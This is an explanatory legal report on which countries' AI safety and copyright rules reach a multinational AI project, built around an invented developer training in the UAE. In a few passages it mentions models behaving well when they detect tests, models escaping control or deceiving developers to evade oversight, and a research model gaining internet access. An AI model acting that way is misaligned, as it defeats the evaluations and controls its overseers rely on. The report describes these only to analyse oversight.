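# Which country's safety rules govern a multinational AI project

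## What decides whose rules apply to a project in several countries?

A company building a large AI model may employ researchers in two countries, rent a data centre in a third, pay people in a fourth to rate the model's answers, and sell the result in dozens more. Each country has its own laws, and no treaty assigns the whole project to one of them. Drug companies met the same problem earlier, when they began to run single clinical trials across many countries. So did scientists who pool patient records from several national health systems.

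The answer depends on jurisdiction, a state's authority over people, things and events. Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law* that no overarching treaty governs it. The law comes from what states habitually do and what other states tolerate. A state may generally apply its rules to a project if it has a genuine connection to the project. The fact that creates this connection is called a connecting factor. Several states can have one at the same time, and no recognised ground for jurisdiction formally outranks the others, so overlap is normal.

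### The facts that tie a project to a country

The least disputed basis for applying a country's rules is that the act took place there. When an offence crosses borders, states commonly claim jurisdiction if any one element of it took place on their territory. It is harder to decide how small that element may be. American courts have accepted emails that passed through a US server and dollar payments that cleared through a bank in New York. Ryngaert finds such fleeting links problematic because the people involved cannot foresee whose law will apply. A single user's question relayed through a server might also be a fleeting link, but months of AI training in one data centre are not.

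A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, and a company counts as a national of the country where it is incorporated. US sanctions rules go further and cover foreign subsidiaries that Americans control. The United States has kept this practice despite protests from other governments.

For AI, nationality matters most in data centres, where the operator often comes from another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American-operated share was 56% by value. A government that builds a data centre at home to keep control of it may thus involve a second government if the operator is foreign. The figures are rough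 because investment value stands in for computing capacity and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

The third connection is a project's effects within a country. The American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, recognises jurisdiction over conduct with "a substantial effect" in a state's territory. American courts have used this idea against foreign cartels since the 1940s, and the EU has since relied on it against American technology companies. Sale is a narrower and safer ground for jurisdiction. A company chooses where to sell, so it can hardly complain of surprise when those countries' rules apply, whereas effects may occur in countries where it never did business.

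Funding conditions and contracts work differently, because they bind people who have agreed to them. A funder can attach conditions to a grant that apply wherever the money is spent. Under the Common Rule, the US rule for federally supported research on people, the funding agency names the single ethics committee for a study or accepts the one that the lead institution proposes. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, described this arrangement in comments reported by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Private parties can also choose by contract which court will hear their disputes. They cannot use a contract to avoid a country's public safety law, but they can agree to additional duties. For instance, a data centre operator could require its customers to keep records of large training runs.

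Which facts should decide whose rules apply to an AI system remains an open question. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a 2026 paper on building AI systems that follow the law, lists as candidates where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. For many systems, these places are in four different countries.

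### An invented project

A hypothetical company has its head office in California, revenue above $500 million and a research team in London. It trains a model with 3×10^26 arithmetic operations in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and uses human raters in Kenya. It uses the model internally for four months, then releases it in the United States, the European Union and South Korea. Lawyers call it internal deployment when a developer uses its own model before releasing it or without releasing it at all.

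| Stage | What happens | Countries with a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raters in Kenya judge the model's answers | Kenya (place of work), United States (company's seat) |
| Training | The data centre in the UAE runs the computation | UAE (place of the act), United States (seat), and the UK if the London team directs the run |
| Internal deployment | The company uses the model for its own work | United States (seat), and each country where staff use the model or servers run it |
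| Testing | Testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | United States (seat), and wherever testers and servers are |
| Release | The company offers the model to customers | United States, EU and South Korea (place of sale) |
| Use | Customers put the model to work | The places of sale, and any country with substantial effects |

Only the United States has a connection to the project at every stage. The EU and South Korea have no obvious connection until release, and by then the company has trained the model and used it for four months. Kenya and the UAE have a strong basis for applying their rules while the work is under way, but a weak one once the model has left. Many countries' AI laws do not use the connection available to them.

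### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state can lawfully make a rule about conduct abroad and still have no lawful way to enforce it there. The leading authority is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. A French and a Turkish vessel had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted a French national. The court ruled in Turkey's favour by its president's casting vote.

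Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, draws three principles from the judgment. International law sets the limits of a state's reach, so no state can set them alone. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a specific rule or agreement allows it. A state can more easily justify making laws about foreign conduct, or judging such conduct at home, but it needs a sufficient connection to that conduct. The court worded this last principle more loosely, and Kamminga and Ryngaert both think that state practice does not support the court's wording.

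Enforcement here means acts such as arresting a suspect, seizing evidence or inspecting a building. The EU could make an extraterritorial rule, one that applies to conduct outside its borders, on how a developer must train any model it sells in Europe. It could not send inspectors into the data centre in the UAE without that country's consent, but it could fine the developer's European business or keep the model off the market. Because their markets are large, the EU and the United States can influence what a developer does elsewhere by making market access conditional on it. Kenya can regulate the firm that employs the raters, but the developer can move that work to another country.

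A court may order a company within its jurisdiction to produce data that the company stores abroad. Western states increasingly issue or plan such orders, and Ryngaert regards their legality as unsettled. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws requiring this of their own companies. They also warn that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, because the outcome depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

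### Which projects pass

If several countries have a valid claim on the same project, whether it is allowed depends on how they combine their decisions. In this section, a country's set means all the conceivable projects it would permit. It would forbid all others.

If every country must approve, a project passes only when it lies in all the sets at once, which is their intersection. Under lead-site approval, one country, regulator or committee reviews the project on behalf of the others, and the lead's set alone decides. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's completed reviews as good enough. If they do so without conditions, one approval anywhere opens every door, and whatever lies in at least one set (the union) passes. In symbols, with P₁ to Pₙ for the countries' sets and P_L for the lead's:

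P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ⊆ P_L ⊆ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

Whichever country leads, lead-site approval is never stricter than unanimity and never laxer than unrestricted mutual recognition. The more the countries disagree about which projects to permit, the wider the gap between unanimity and mutual recognition. If they all permit the same projects, the choice of method affects only cost and delay, not which projects pass.

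Companies often prefer a shortcut, the strictest-standard rule, in which they run the whole project under the most demanding country's rules. This works when every other country also allows whatever that country allows. For example, if one country requires developers to keep test records for one year, another for two and a third for five, a developer who keeps them for five years satisfies all three. If no country's rules meet this condition, there is no strictest country.

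Many rules can't be ranked on a single scale of strictness. One country might require outside testing before release but have no rules on the treatment of raters, while another protects raters but requires no tests. Each would permit projects that the other forbids, so neither is stricter overall. A developer could satisfy both, but no legislature has enacted that combined standard and no single regulator checks compliance with it. Existing AI policies also differ in kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 comparison, contrasts South Korea's framework act with the voluntary tools of Japan and Singapore, and finds some of the most demanding obligations in draft bills from countries such as Kenya.

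Contradictory duties are worse because a project cannot meet both. For example, one country might order the company to keep the raters' names for five years while another orders it to delete them after one. Sanctions law has produced such conflicts. In 1996 the US Congress penalised foreign firms that dealt in property expropriated by Cuba. Affected states responded with what Kamminga calls "blocking statutes", laws that typically forbid a country's own companies to obey the foreign measure. The US eventually suspended enforcement. However diligent a company is, it can escape such a conflict only if a government gives way or grants an exemption, or if the company takes one of the countries out of the project.

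### Five reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers sometimes make errors in applying their country's rules, which the comparison of sets does not account for. The method of combining their decisions determines which errors remain in the final decision.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, modelled two ways of arranging fallible reviewers. In a "hierarchy", every reviewer must approve a project. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, and a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the next. Hierarchies reject more good projects, while polyarchies accept more bad ones. If a committee of n members needs at least k approvals and each member approves with probability p, the chance of approval is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

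Suppose five national reviewers each approve 10% of dangerous projects and refuse 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The error rates are invented.

| Who must approve | Dangerous project passes | Safe project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |
| At least four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One reviewer for everyone | 10% | 10% |
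| Any one, with the developer free to try each in turn | 41% | 0.001% |

The top left figure is 0.1⁵, and the 41% is 1 − 0.9⁵. The 1988 paper *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* states more generally that, in a committee of fixed size, requiring more agreement reduces wrongful approvals but also increases wrongful refusals.

Which error matters more depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz derive the condition for two reviewers, and with the error rates above it also holds for five. Requiring all five approvals is better than requiring only one if and only if the expected loss from dangerous projects exceeds the expected gain from safe ones. If one project in a hundred is dangerous, the loss from a dangerous project has to be more than 99 times the gain from a safe one. For unanimity to be better than a simple majority of three, the loss has to be about 4,600 times the gain. Someone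 who thinks a bad AI model could cause a catastrophe may accept that ratio, but it would be hard to defend for most medicines or software.

The outcome in the bottom row can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning agents can go ahead alone, the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be too high. In the paper's example, with only four agents judging a clearly harmful initiative, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. Leaving the matter to national law does not help, because the country with the most favourable view is the most likely to allow the initiative. The paper also notes that when everyone must agree, a single over-cautious party can block something worthwhile.

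Real reviewers can disagree as sharply as those in the illustration. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, set up a fictitious device company and sent plans for a fake trial to three real ethics committees, the bodies that must approve research on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) presented the investigation to Congress. According to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, two committees condemned the plan, one calling it "a piece of junk", while the third judged it probably safe and approved it unanimously. Three committees are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a sponsor (the party legally responsible for a trial) who tried each in turn would have obtained approval.

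The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the reviewers' errors are independent. Five regulators who read the same test results from the same developer will tend to miss the same things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could mislead all five reviewers. Suppose half of each reviewer's 10% error rate comes from such a shared blind spot. A dangerous project then gets past all five in 5% of cases, which is 5,000 times the figure in the table. The chance that a developer finds at least one lenient reviewer falls from 41% to about 28%, because the reviewers' errors overlap. If the errors are fully shared, every row of the table reads 10%, because the other four reviews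 catch nothing that the first one missed.

Telling reviewers about earlier refusals also changes the result. If each later reviewer copies the first refusal, trying again achieves nothing, and both error rates return to 10%. If knowing about the refusal only halves a later reviewer's chance of missing the danger, the dangerous project still finds an approval in about 27% of cases. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration considered requiring such disclosure, after government inspectors had heard of a few sponsors who switched committees without telling the new one. The agency also recognized that a committee might defensively follow a well-known institution whose decision was wrong.

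FDA dropped the idea four years later. According to its *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), most of the 55 comments it received came from people with little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice, and the agency concluded that the problem did not exist or was too small to need a rule. The comments are weak evidence that the problem is absent, because a committee that refuses a study may never learn that another one approved it. By contrast, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) lets a sponsor whose drug trial was refused apply again to any member state concerned, but requires the new application to identify the old one and highlight what has changed.

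### Ways out

A developer that dislikes the result can try to change which sets count. This is regulatory arbitrage, arranging a project so that it falls under a country with weaker rules. The simplest form is to leave a country out, which removes one set from the intersection and lets more projects pass. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, calls the choice not to develop in strict regions "regulatory flight". Some countries are much harder to leave than others. Our invented company could replace its Kenyan raters within weeks, but leaving the EU would mean giving up one of the world's largest markets.

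OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions that argument and notes that supposed havens have rules too, citing Baidu's chatbot ERNIE, which waited about six months for a mandatory Chinese security assessment.

A company may also try to avoid EU rules while still using AI to help make decisions about Europeans. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a firm that runs its model outside the EU and passes the output to a person, also outside, who then makes the decisions. The firm could argue that Europe receives only a human decision, not AI output. The EU's AI Act has language against such circumvention, but the researchers think the human's role still leaves room for dispute.

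When one approval covers several countries, the developer will want to choose who reviews the project. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that developers may pick the authority that seems least strict when they enter sandboxes, the supervised programmes in which national authorities let companies develop and test AI systems. For drug trials, the European Union limits this choice. If several member states want to lead a review, or none does, the states concerned decide among themselves which one will lead.

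Splitting the project is harder to spot, because each country's reviewers see only their own part, which may be acceptable there even if no country would permit the whole. In the invented project, reviewers in Kenya see a contract for rating text, those in the UAE see a tenant in a data centre, and those in the UK see a research office. AI projects are well suited to splitting because a finished model is easy to move across borders, while the legality of training it varies from place to place, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes. Courts do not always accept such a split. When Google faced claims under an Illinois law on biometric data, it argued that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. Yew and colleagues report that the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from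 Illinois.

Finally, a developer can work at a stage that no rule covers. If a country's duties begin at release, they don't cover anything before it, including four months of internal use of a very capable model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that use by a foreign developer's staff inside the EU could fall under the Act, wherever the company built the model. That argument would not cover use by staff in California or London, which are outside the EU. Research exemptions can also leave commercial work uncovered when a company labels it as research.

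It is unclear how often AI companies do any of this. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act in 2025 and argued largely from precedents in other fields. States can respond on a ground Ryngaert calls anti-evasion, under which a state may apply its law abroad to an artificial arrangement meant to escape that law. This ground does not cover genuine business between foreign parties with no other link to the state. A company that trains in the UAE can say it chose the location for its electricity and available chips, and a regulator would have to show that these reasons were a pretext.

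## Which AI laws reach across borders, and at what stage?

Most AI safety laws apply to a foreign developer because it offers a model, or people use the model's output, in the country or state that made the law. For the invented company, EU and South Korean laws therefore apply mainly at release. California can regulate the company much earlier because its head office is there and the state's law covers what a developer does with a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

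### Sale and output in the EU

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act sets out several links to the Union that bring a company or public body under the Act. The Act covers providers, meaning companies that develop AI and offer it under their own name, if they place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It covers deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems, if they are in the Union. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere when people use their system's output in the Union.

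The rule on output has the widest reach and the least certain limits. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) notes that a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, refers to output intended for use in the EU, while the article that sets the rule requires only that the output be used there. Suppose a Kenyan consultancy writes a report with AI and its client forwards the report to Paris without telling anyone. The consultancy would fall under the article's wording but not the recital's. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but don't let them override it, so the consultancy could not be sure it was exempt.

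This rule applies to AI systems and doesn't mention models. In the Act, a system is a working product such as a chatbot, and a general-purpose model is the trained component inside it. Model developers have duties under the Act if they place a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list offering the model for download or through an online interface as examples, so a developer can place a model on the market without opening an office in Europe. The guidelines do not bind courts, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

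A developer's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on how much computation was used to train the model. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, one that could affect the whole EU market. Its developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The invented model, at 3×10^26 operations, is 3,000 times the first threshold and 30 times the second. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds count only the computation used in training, and that none adds a duty for the computation used to run the model.

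Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

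Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in 2026 but left its connecting factors and both research exclusions unchanged. The amendments to Article 2 mainly concern AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts. The Commission may relax some of the AI Act's requirements for these products where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties on general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

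### Research and internal use under the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion covers commercial work, so the Act wouldn't apply to the rating in Kenya or the training in the UAE, even if the company did both in Paris.

A separate exclusion covers models and systems that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It continues to apply once the model is in use, but the invented company could not rely on it because it always meant to sell its model. A company that builds a model only to help design its next one would have a better argument, but whether such work counts as scientific research is unsettled. Yew and colleagues cite conflicting precedents from other fields. Japan killed about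 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits. In American patent cases, defendants failed when they tried to use an exemption for experiments to protect work that earned them money.

Some of the Act's duties nonetheless apply during development. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may know this before training starts. A provider of a systemic-risk model must also assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, which the EU's code of practice takes to include development before release. But the Act defines a provider partly by whether it places a model on the market. A company that has never sold a model in the EU could argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission while it is training one in the UAE, and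 if it never sells a model in the EU, it never acquires these duties.

Whether the Act covers internal deployment is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The commentary's most persuasive argument for coverage is that developers usually build a model into a working system, such as a coding agent, before staff use it, and that supplying this system for the company's own use in the Union counts as putting it into service. On this reading, a recital then treats the model inside the system as placed on the market, so the duties on models apply.

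The main objection comes from the same recital, which exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, so the Commission seems to accept that at least some internal use counts.

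The invented company has no staff in the Union, so the argument for coverage probably does not apply to it. That could change if it opened an EU office and sent the system's research output there, because people would then be using the output in the Union. Four months is a realistic period for internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. It also cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

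### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies based on the models they train. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Once training begins, intending to use that much computation is enough, so the invented company qualifies on the first day. It is also a large frontier developer because it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

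New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. All three laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

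Unlike the EU's law, each law also expressly covers internal deployment. The framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless it sets or agrees to another schedule. On the default schedule, the invented company would owe one summary during its four months of internal use, before any customer had seen the model.

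The laws differ mainly in their ties to the state and in their deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework from January 2028 |
| Tie to the state | None in the text | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | None for most duties, but developers active in the state must file a disclosure statement |
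| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Illinois alone also requires yearly independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

Under its territorial clause, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would not cover the model during the four months of internal use if the company has no staff or servers in New York. The Act would apply once the model is released there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, but the clause also covers models developed in the state and offered only elsewhere. Under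 all three laws, companies that only host or use another developer's model are not frontier developers, so the operator of the data centre in the UAE would have no duties under them.

California's law does not say where it applies, but this makes little difference to a company based there. A French developer that sells in California, however, could argue that the legislature did not mean to regulate its training in France, because American courts generally presume that a statute does not apply abroad. The courts have been more willing to uphold conditions on local sales. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. By analogy, California has a stronger case for requiring a transparency report from anyone who sells a model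 in the state than for requiring summaries of how a French company uses its model in Paris.

The differences between the states' laws may have little practical effect on most large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their advanced models across the country.

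### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace these state laws with a federal one, but had not done so by early December 2026. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. New York has since opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

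Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it would reach well into development.

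A fourth text, a draft AI safety bill, would override some state laws. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was circulating it in Congress before Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the company considered the bill's wording on state laws imprecise and would rewrite it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created a federal reporting duty that began at the training stage. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if training was still under way or only planned. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

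### South Korea and China

Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in the country. Releasing a model in South Korea clearly meets this test, but training it in the UAE months earlier probably does not, because a model that nobody in South Korea can use yet has no obvious effect on users there.

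Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions, including how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be. The invented model meets the threshold but may not meet the other conditions.

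A foreign developer with no office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative under Article 36 if it meets any one of several size tests. One test is yearly AI service sales of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), which the invented company would almost certainly meet. The representative handles safety filings with the science ministry, and the developer is responsible for the representative's violations. The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won (about $20,000).

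China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public there. Offering a covered service also makes the provider subject to rules on training, such as using data from lawful sources. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. The invented company does not offer its model in China, so the measures do not apply to any stage of its project.

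### The countries where the work takes place

The UK, the UAE and Kenya have the strongest territorial claim on the early stages but use it least. The UK has no statute on training advanced models. In September 2026, Ansari listed a British code of practice for frontier AI as still emerging and without statutory force. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The London team must comply with the same data protection and employment law as any other UK office.

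The UAE has data protection laws but no general AI safety law requiring developers to test models or report incidents during training. The chips in its data centres may face stricter rules than the training itself. In 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to cover exports to the UAE, and licence conditions can bind data centre operators there. These rules are meant mainly to keep the chips away from China and are not designed to make the resulting model safe.

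Kenya's AI legislation is still in draft, but general laws, including the Data Protection Act of 2019, cover the raters' working conditions and personal data. Using a contractor may not shield a foreign company from Kenyan courts. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to pursue claims there against Meta, the owner of Facebook, although a contractor had employed them. The court did not decide whether Meta had done wrong. Rating an AI model's answers is similar work, so the invented company could face similar claims. These would concern the treatment of workers, not the safety of the model.

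### What regulators have enforced

Few of the AI laws could have built much of an enforcement record against foreign developers by December 2026. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* dates the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models to 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has had that power for only four months. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year of its law. California has been able to seek penalties since January 2026, but most developers its law covers are American.

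Privacy law has a longer record. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. That year, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) over a data leak. OpenAI wanted to keep its customers in both countries.

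Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, collected photographs of Europeans from the internet but had no office or comparable business in the EU. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because it had not complied. These cases suggest that an extraterritorial rule works well only against a developer that wants access to the market. The invented company sells in the EU and South Korea, so it has reason to obey both jurisdictions' rules, but only once it plans to release its model there.

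### Duties before and after release

Safety problems can arise before a model is released. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

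Suppose the same thing happened while the invented company was training its model in the UAE. The AI Act excludes work at this stage, the incident would not affect South Korea's market or users, and the UAE has no law requiring a report. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, but three of its four definitions of such an incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model reached the internet through a configuration error and hurt nobody, the incident would meet none of these definitions.

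California's duty to report an incident could also depend on when in training the incident happens. The duty concerns frontier models, which the state defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of 3×10^26 operations passes that threshold a third of the way through, so an incident before that point might not involve a frontier model.

None of the laws described here would expressly require the company to stop training after such an incident. California's law could do so indirectly, because it penalizes large developers that break their own published frameworks. If the company's framework promised a pause after a containment failure, continuing to train would be a violation. Without that promise, the company would decide whether to stop.

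Duties therefore generally begin at release in the EU, South Korea and China, but in California the invented company has duties from the first day of training. Most of the California duties require it to publish and report, and leave it to choose its own safety measures. The table applies each law to the project as if all three state laws were fully in force, as they will be from January 2028.

| Stage | EU | California and Illinois | New York | South Korea | UK, UAE and Kenya |
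|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (rating in Kenya) | Excluded | No duties towards raters | None | None | Kenyan labour and data protection law |
| Training (in the UAE) | Excluded, but the company may have to give notice that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Published risk framework, reports of critical incidents | None, unless part of the development is in the state | Probably none | No specific AI safety duty |
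| Internal deployment (four months) | Probably none without EU staff or use of output in the EU | Summaries of risk assessments every three months, reports of critical incidents | The same, if the model operates in the state | Probably none | No specific AI safety duty |
| Testing | Excluded, except real-world tests, but the company must evaluate a systemic-risk model it sells | Framework must describe the use of outside assessors | The same, if the state has a tie to the model | Probably none | Voluntary testing in the UK |
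| Release | Documentation, risk reduction, authorised representative | Transparency report, and a disclosure statement in Illinois | Transparency report and disclosure statement | Domestic representative, and risk management if the model meets all the conditions | None, as the company does not release the model there |
| Use | Reports of serious incidents, duties on some business users | Reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (Illinois) | Reports within 72 hours | Notices to users, incident monitoring for the largest systems | General law, if anyone there uses the model |

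## Can a developer avoid a rule by training the model abroad?

A developer can avoid a rule by training abroad if the rule covers only training done inside the country. Copyright law usually works this way, though copyright owners have gone to court over how far it reaches. AI safety laws mostly depend on who the developer is or where it sells the model, so training abroad is less likely to avoid them.

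### Copyright and the place of training

To train a model, a developer downloads text or pictures, stores them and runs them through the model. This copying may infringe copyright unless the owner has agreed or the law makes an exception. A court has to know which country's law applies before it can decide whether the copying infringes.

EU courts decide copyright claims over AI training in two steps, as Poesen (2025) explains in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*. Under the Rome II Regulation, which determines whose law governs claims that don't arise from a contract, the court first applies the law under which the owner claims protection. That law protects the owner only against copying in its own country. A photographer who invokes French law against copying in the UAE therefore loses at the second step, regardless of French rules on training,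 but might still have a claim under UAE law.

Training involves several acts of copying, and each may fall under a different law. The invented company trains in the UAE, but if its engineers had first downloaded photographs to a server in London, British law would cover those copies.

Poesen warns that developers can train a model in a lenient country and then sell it in a strict one. In the EU, for example, copyright owners can opt out of commercial training with a machine-readable notice. American courts consider whether the copying was "fair use", and owners have no equivalent right to opt out. But training in a country that looks lenient can still be expensive. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

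### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. Stability said it had trained the model outside the UK. In December 2023 the judge let the training claim go to trial so that the court could hear evidence on where the training took place. Getty dropped the claim before closing submissions because, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. Stability's British head office made no difference, and the court did not need to consider why the company had trained elsewhere.

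Getty still had an argument about imports. As Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* explains, British law forbids a company from importing or dealing in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were an infringing copy because producing them in Britain would have been unlawful.

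On 4 November 2025 the judge accepted that an article could be intangible but rejected the rest of the argument. She found that the weights were not a copy of Getty's pictures because they had never stored them, only patterns learned from them (summarised in Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025)). So Stability was not liable for bringing the model into Britain, even if training it there would have infringed copyright.

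The ruling is under appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable at a hearing due around early November 2026. A win for Getty would make it riskier to bring a foreign-trained model into the UK.

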